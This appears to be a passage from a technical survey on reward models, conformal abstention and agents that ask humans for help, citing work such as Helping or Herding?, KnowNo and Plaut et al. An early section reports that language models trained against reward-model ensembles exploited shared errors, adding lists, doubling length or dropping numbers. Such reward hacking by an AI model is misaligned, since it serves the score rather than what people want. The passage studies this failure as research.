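Human ratings can also fit more than one rule. In RLHF, the rewards usually come from a reward model, which developers train to predict which of two replies people will prefer. If people tend to prefer longer summaries, the reward model may learn to reward either length or completeness. Wherever the learned rule differs from what people want, training will push the language model to follow the learned rule.

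One way to detect this is to train several reward models and look for disagreement. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks and three model sizes. They pretrained five networks with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times. On familiar data the 25 were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, for example, their accuracy at predicting preferences between summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best, so the ratings they were trained on fit more than one rule.

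An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. One version takes the average and subtracts the standard deviation, so that disagreement lowers the reward. If five models score a reply at 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, which gives a reward of −1. If all five give it 1, the reward is 1. Using the average alone worked about as well. When the largest reward models selected the best of many summaries, the chosen summaries beat the original model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

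Ensembles of reward models failed when all the members made the same mistake. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human ratings were formatted as lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the model's replies were. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training pushes the language model toward replies unlike any in the ratings, and the reward models can all extrapolate to these replies with the same error.

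*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had reported more encouraging results. In its experiments, ensembles that penalized disagreement prevented this kind of exploitation when selecting among finished replies. They also did so in reinforcement learning when combined with a small penalty for straying from the original model. However, the preference labels came from another reward model rather than from people, which may have made the problem easier.

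*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging can remove independent errors but not shared ones. If each reward model has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the error of the average has a standard deviation of about 0.45 for five models and 0.1 for 100. But if every model overrates lists by 1 point, so does their average. Limited computing resources make shared errors harder to fix. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists ensembles that need fewer resources, including one that attaches several small outputs to a shared network. The members of these ensembles have the same pretraining, whereas the members of Eisenstein and colleagues' best ensembles differed because they were pretrained separately.

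### Does broad pretraining supply the missing concepts?

The classifier in the tank story was trained only on its pictures. A current model has been trained on a great deal of text about tanks, weather and armies, so it can infer that someone sorting Soviet from American tanks probably doesn't care about sunshine. There is evidence that such knowledge helps. Pretraining allowed the bird classifier to pick out the mismatched pictures. Baines and colleagues found that documents can also convey rules that the later examples never demonstrate, though unreliably. Documents describing two such rules raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with them from 19% to 53%.

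The opposing view is that pretraining only makes one interpretation the default. The examples in the charter experiment supported both motives equally, and the model's confident choices reflected what it had read earlier. A strong default can be worse than none, because it suppresses the disagreement between samples that would otherwise prompt a question.

Which view is right depends on how often the default matches what people mean. If nine in ten people who wrote the prompt about the nurse and the fox meant the human rule, a model that favors it 90 to 10 is well calibrated, and asking everyone would mostly waste their time. If only half of them meant it, the model is overconfident. Developers could measure this by asking people who wrote ambiguous prompts which rule they had in mind. The default is probably right most of the time for ordinary tasks. But a user who wants something unusual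 gets the same confident answer as everyone else, and the samples don't show that the model should have asked.

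## Guarantees about when a system will ask

A default that is usually right can still fail a user with an unusual request. The 2016 agenda called for proof that a system will eventually stop making serious mistakes, which no test score can provide. Some methods come with proofs, but every proof depends on assumptions about future cases, the person who answers the questions, or both.

### The basic conformal rule

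Conformal prediction turns any score into a rule with a known average error rate, even if the score is badly calibrated. Suppose a developer has 99 cases with known answers and wants an error rate of at most 10%. For each case, the software scores how poorly the correct answer fits the model's output, for instance as 1 minus the probability the model gave that answer. The developer uses the 90th smallest score as the cut-off. For a new case, the software keeps every answer that scores at or below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.8, it keeps every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%.

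The correct answer to the new case also has a score, which makes 100 in all. If the new case is like the others, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The rule drops the correct answer only if its score is among the ten highest, which happens 10% of the time.

Here, "like the others" means that the cases are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Cases drawn at random from one fixed source meet this condition. If a developer calibrates on trivia and users then ask about medicine, the cases aren't exchangeable, because the medical questions always come last.

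The 10% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Across sets of 99 cases, the true error rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Across sets of 400, it is about 1.5 points.

### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, adapt this idea to a model that either gives one answer or abstains:

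1. The developer collects $n$ questions with correct answers.
2. The model answers each question once, always picking the most probable token, and ten more times at temperature 0.9. It then estimates how many of the ten match its first answer. This estimate is the confidence score.
3. The software checks each first answer against the correct one.
4. For every possible cut-off, the software counts the wrong answers $W$ that the system would have shown, meaning those with a score at or above the cut-off.
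5. It chooses the lowest cut-off that satisfies

$$\frac{W+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

6. For a new question, the system answers if the score reaches the cut-off and abstains otherwise.

Here $\alpha$ is the error limit. Adding 1 to $W$ treats the new question as if the system will get it wrong. With 99 questions and a 10% limit, the cut-off may let through at most nine wrong answers. With ten questions and a 5% limit, no cut-off works, since 1/11 is about 9%. The system then has to abstain every time, and it did so in the experiments. If the questions are exchangeable, then on average the system will show wrong answers for at most a fraction $\alpha$ of new questions.

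The researchers tested the method with an early Gemini Pro model on trivia and on puzzles about people's schedules. The table shows results for the largest calibration sets, which had 800 trivia questions and 3,200 puzzles. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Questions | Limit | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Abstained | Wrong answers, share of those shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
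| Schedule puzzles | 5% | 3.5% | 33% | 5% |
| Schedule puzzles | 10% | 8.2% | 12% | 9% |
| Trivia | 10% | 7.1% | 65% | 20% |
| Trivia | 20% | 14.2% | 12% | 16% |

The error rate stayed within the limit in every row. But the limit applies to all questions, including those on which the system abstains, so the error rate among the answers users see can be higher. On trivia with a 10% limit, the system answered 35% of the questions and got a fifth of those wrong, a larger share than with the 20% limit. The score evidently ranked trivia answers poorly near the top of the scale, so the higher cut-off removed mostly correct ones. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which a system could also meet by never answering.

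One version of the system used a plain count of matches from 0 to 10 as its score, and with a 10% limit it abstained on every trivia question. This is probably because all ten samples matched a wrong answer on about 10% of the questions or more, so even the strictest cut-off let too many errors through.

### Why an average limit permits a disaster

A limit on the average error rate doesn't control who receives the errors. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard, and the system shows wrong answers to 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones. The average is 10%, so the system meets a 10% limit, but someone who asks only hard questions will see wrong answers to about 18% of them.

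A wrong film title and a fatal dose also each count as one error under the limit. A developer can give serious mistakes more weight, but this takes far more data. If the worst mistake counts as a loss of 1,000, the 1 added to $W$ becomes 1,000. To keep the average loss below 0.1, the developer then needs about 10,000 calibration questions, even if the system makes no mistakes on them. The limit would still allow one such mistake in every 10,000 questions, or 100 a day for a service that answers a million questions a day.

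### A robot that asks which bowl

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use the conformal rule to decide when a robot should ask a person. In one of their examples, a user tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, has a language model propose four next steps and adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model gives each option a probability, and the conformal rule discards the improbable ones. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose.

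Suppose the cut-off is 20%, and the model gives 55% to the plastic bowl, 30% to the metal one and 5% to each of the other options. Both bowls are above the cut-off, so the robot asks. If the plastic bowl had 85%, no other option could reach 20%, and the robot would go ahead without asking.

In a task with several steps, the robot's earlier actions affect what it faces later, so the steps aren't exchangeable. KnowNo therefore treats the whole task as one case and scores it by the lowest confidence the model gave to any correct step, so the error limit covers the entire task.

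The researchers tested KnowNo on real robots against a simpler method, which adds options from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a set level. They tuned the simpler method to choose correct plans as often as KnowNo did.

| Test and target | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen tasks, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
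| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting toy food in several steps, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |

KnowNo met both targets for correct plans. It completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks, because a robot can fail to carry out a correct plan, and the guarantee doesn't cover such failures. The robot also asked for help in 67% of these tasks, although it needed help in only about 38%, since the model's first choice was right in the other 62%.

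When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was worse at choosing among the options, the share of correct plans stayed at 87% but requests for help rose to 86%. The guarantee holds however poor the model's probabilities are, because worse probabilities lead to more requests for help. The models date from 2023, so these rates are a poor guide to current planners.

### Asking a mentor to avoid catastrophe

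Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a problem closer to the agenda's demand that serious mistakes end. At each step, an agent faces a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance $\mu_t$ of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the agent never observes this chance. Over $T$ steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product

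$$\mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \dots \times \mu_T$$

An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely, so a low average risk is not enough. The goal is for the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero as $T$ grows. The share of steps on which the agent asks should also approach zero.

In general, no agent can achieve both. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 sections. Each section has its own safe action, and knowing it for one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action for at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, where it spends about 900,000 steps, and half of its guesses are wrong. If each wrong guess carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, the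 agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is perfectly safe. The theorem extends this to any agent that asks questions less and less often. In the worst case, its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100%.

Gulati and colleagues cite the paper only for this negative result. But the researchers also prove that both goals are possible under these assumptions:

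- **The mentor.** The mentor is always available and follows a fixed policy, which need not be the best one.
- **A known set of policies.** The agent has a set of candidate policies that includes the mentor's. This is realizability again.
- **Learnability.** The set has a finite Littlestone dimension, or it has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth.
- **Local generalization.** In situation $x$, copying what the mentor would do in another situation $x'$ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$.
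- **Measurable distance.** The agent can compute how far a new situation is from those it has asked about.

The two dimensions measure how varied a set of policies is. For policies with two possible actions, the VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the set contains every combination of actions. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary who picks the situations can force on the best possible learner. Policies of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such policy brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not the nearer. Their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep choosing distances inside the range that is still undecided. Smooth inputs prevent this, because the adversary may choose only a probability distribution that is not too concentrated in any region.

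The algorithm has two parts. One learns to predict the mentor's actions by asking the mentor at random times and giving less weight to candidate policies that predicted the wrong action. The other makes the agent ask before taking any action that the mentor has never chosen in a sufficiently similar situation. The learning part limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. Unlike a KWIK learner, the agent can still make mistakes, but their combined risk shrinks toward zero.

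The similarity check depends on local generalization. If any deviation from the mentor could be fatal, the agent would have to make no mistakes, which is provably impossible in general, even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also do useful work where some actions can't be undone. The agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps with questions still approaches zero. The trouble is how slowly this happens. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the limit on the share of steps with questions is proportional to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The table leaves out constant factors:

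| Numbers describing a situation | Limit on questions over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the limit down to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% of steps | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

If an agent compared situations using the 4,096 numbers of a Llama 3.1 8B hidden state, the guarantee would give no useful limit on how often it asks. An agent might ask less often than the limit allows, and the researchers expect initial data to improve their agent considerably, since it starts out knowing nothing about its environment. They write that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

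They also acknowledge that exact distances amount to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. In one of their examples, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the distance measure has to place them far apart. The tank classifier would have had the same difficulty. If the distance measure depended mainly on brightness, an American tank on a sunny day would be close to the Soviet ones, and the agent would not ask.

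### When no candidate rule is exactly right

The mentor results, like basic KWIK learning, assume that the truth is among the candidates (realizability). Szita and Szepesvári developed agnostic KWIK learning for cases where even the best candidate is somewhat wrong. They proved that an efficient agnostic KWIK learner can still serve as the basis for an efficient reinforcement learning system.

The drawback is the number of questions the system may have to ask. Szita and Szepesvári found that learning can become substantially slower even on simple problems. For linear rules, the number of labels needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables. If it doubled with each variable, 30 variables would require about a billion labels. The answers are also only approximately right, so serious mistakes may continue if the remaining error is large enough. The conformal methods avoid this problem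 because they make no assumption about the true rule, but their guarantee holds only on average.

### Applying the proofs to a general-purpose assistant

A chatbot's answers are open-ended. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. KnowNo, by contrast, reduces each decision to five options, and the mentor algorithm needs a finite list of actions, with a separate learner for each.

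Conformal abstention works with free text, but it needs a way to judge whether an answer is right. On the schedule puzzles, where many answers were long, a word-overlap measure misjudged 45 of 100 answers that the researchers checked by hand. A language model judge with a calibrated threshold made four mistakes. From this they calculate that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one. The true rate behind the 3.5% in the table could therefore be as high as 8.5%, which is above the 5% limit.

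Users also change what they ask in response to the system. In the example with easy and hard questions, people might come to trust the system and bring it more hard ones. If the hard share rises from 50% to 90%, the share of questions that get a wrong answer rises from 10% to 16.4%, even with the same model and cut-off. Recalibrating on recent questions would help, but only until the questions change again. The mentor results are stronger here because, with a finite Littlestone dimension, they hold even if an adversary chooses each situation after seeing everything the agent has done. But people change their minds, and these results still require a mentor whose policy stays fixed.

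The person may not know the answer either. Ren and colleagues assume that people choose correctly whenever the robot asks. If people chose wrongly one time in ten, the share of correct plans in the kitchen could fall from 87% to about 80%, below the target. The mentor guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent that learns from a reckless person can become equally reckless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI for a high-stakes purpose if no sufficiently safe mentor exists.

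This limitation matters more for systems that know more than the people they ask, the case the agenda's fifth test covers. An agent can sometimes surpass its mentor. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues describes a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent approaches the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. But the proof assumes a finite number of situations and of hypotheses about the world.

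### When a measured error rate is enough

Most people who use a chatbot don't need a proof. If a wrong answer wastes only a few minutes and the user can correct it, a measured error rate of 5% may be acceptable, especially if the alternative is a search that also goes wrong sometimes. Conformal calibration is useful in these cases because it sets the cut-off based on an error rate the user has chosen.

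Measurement is much less useful for rare, irreparable mistakes. If a system gets through $n$ independent test cases without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. Supporting a claim of one failure in a million therefore takes about three million cases without a failure, and the cases must be representative of future use. Small risks also accumulate over many actions. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per action has a 63% chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 actions. A system's average error rate on ordinary inputs is also a poor guide to how often it will fail when someone is looking for inputs that make it fail.

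Under the negative theorem, an agent can still simply ask before every action that could do irreparable harm. If only one action in a thousand is of this kind, the agent asks at a low, steady rate. But it has to recognize those actions, which can require knowledge it lacks. For example, it can't tell from a command to delete a folder whether a backup exists.
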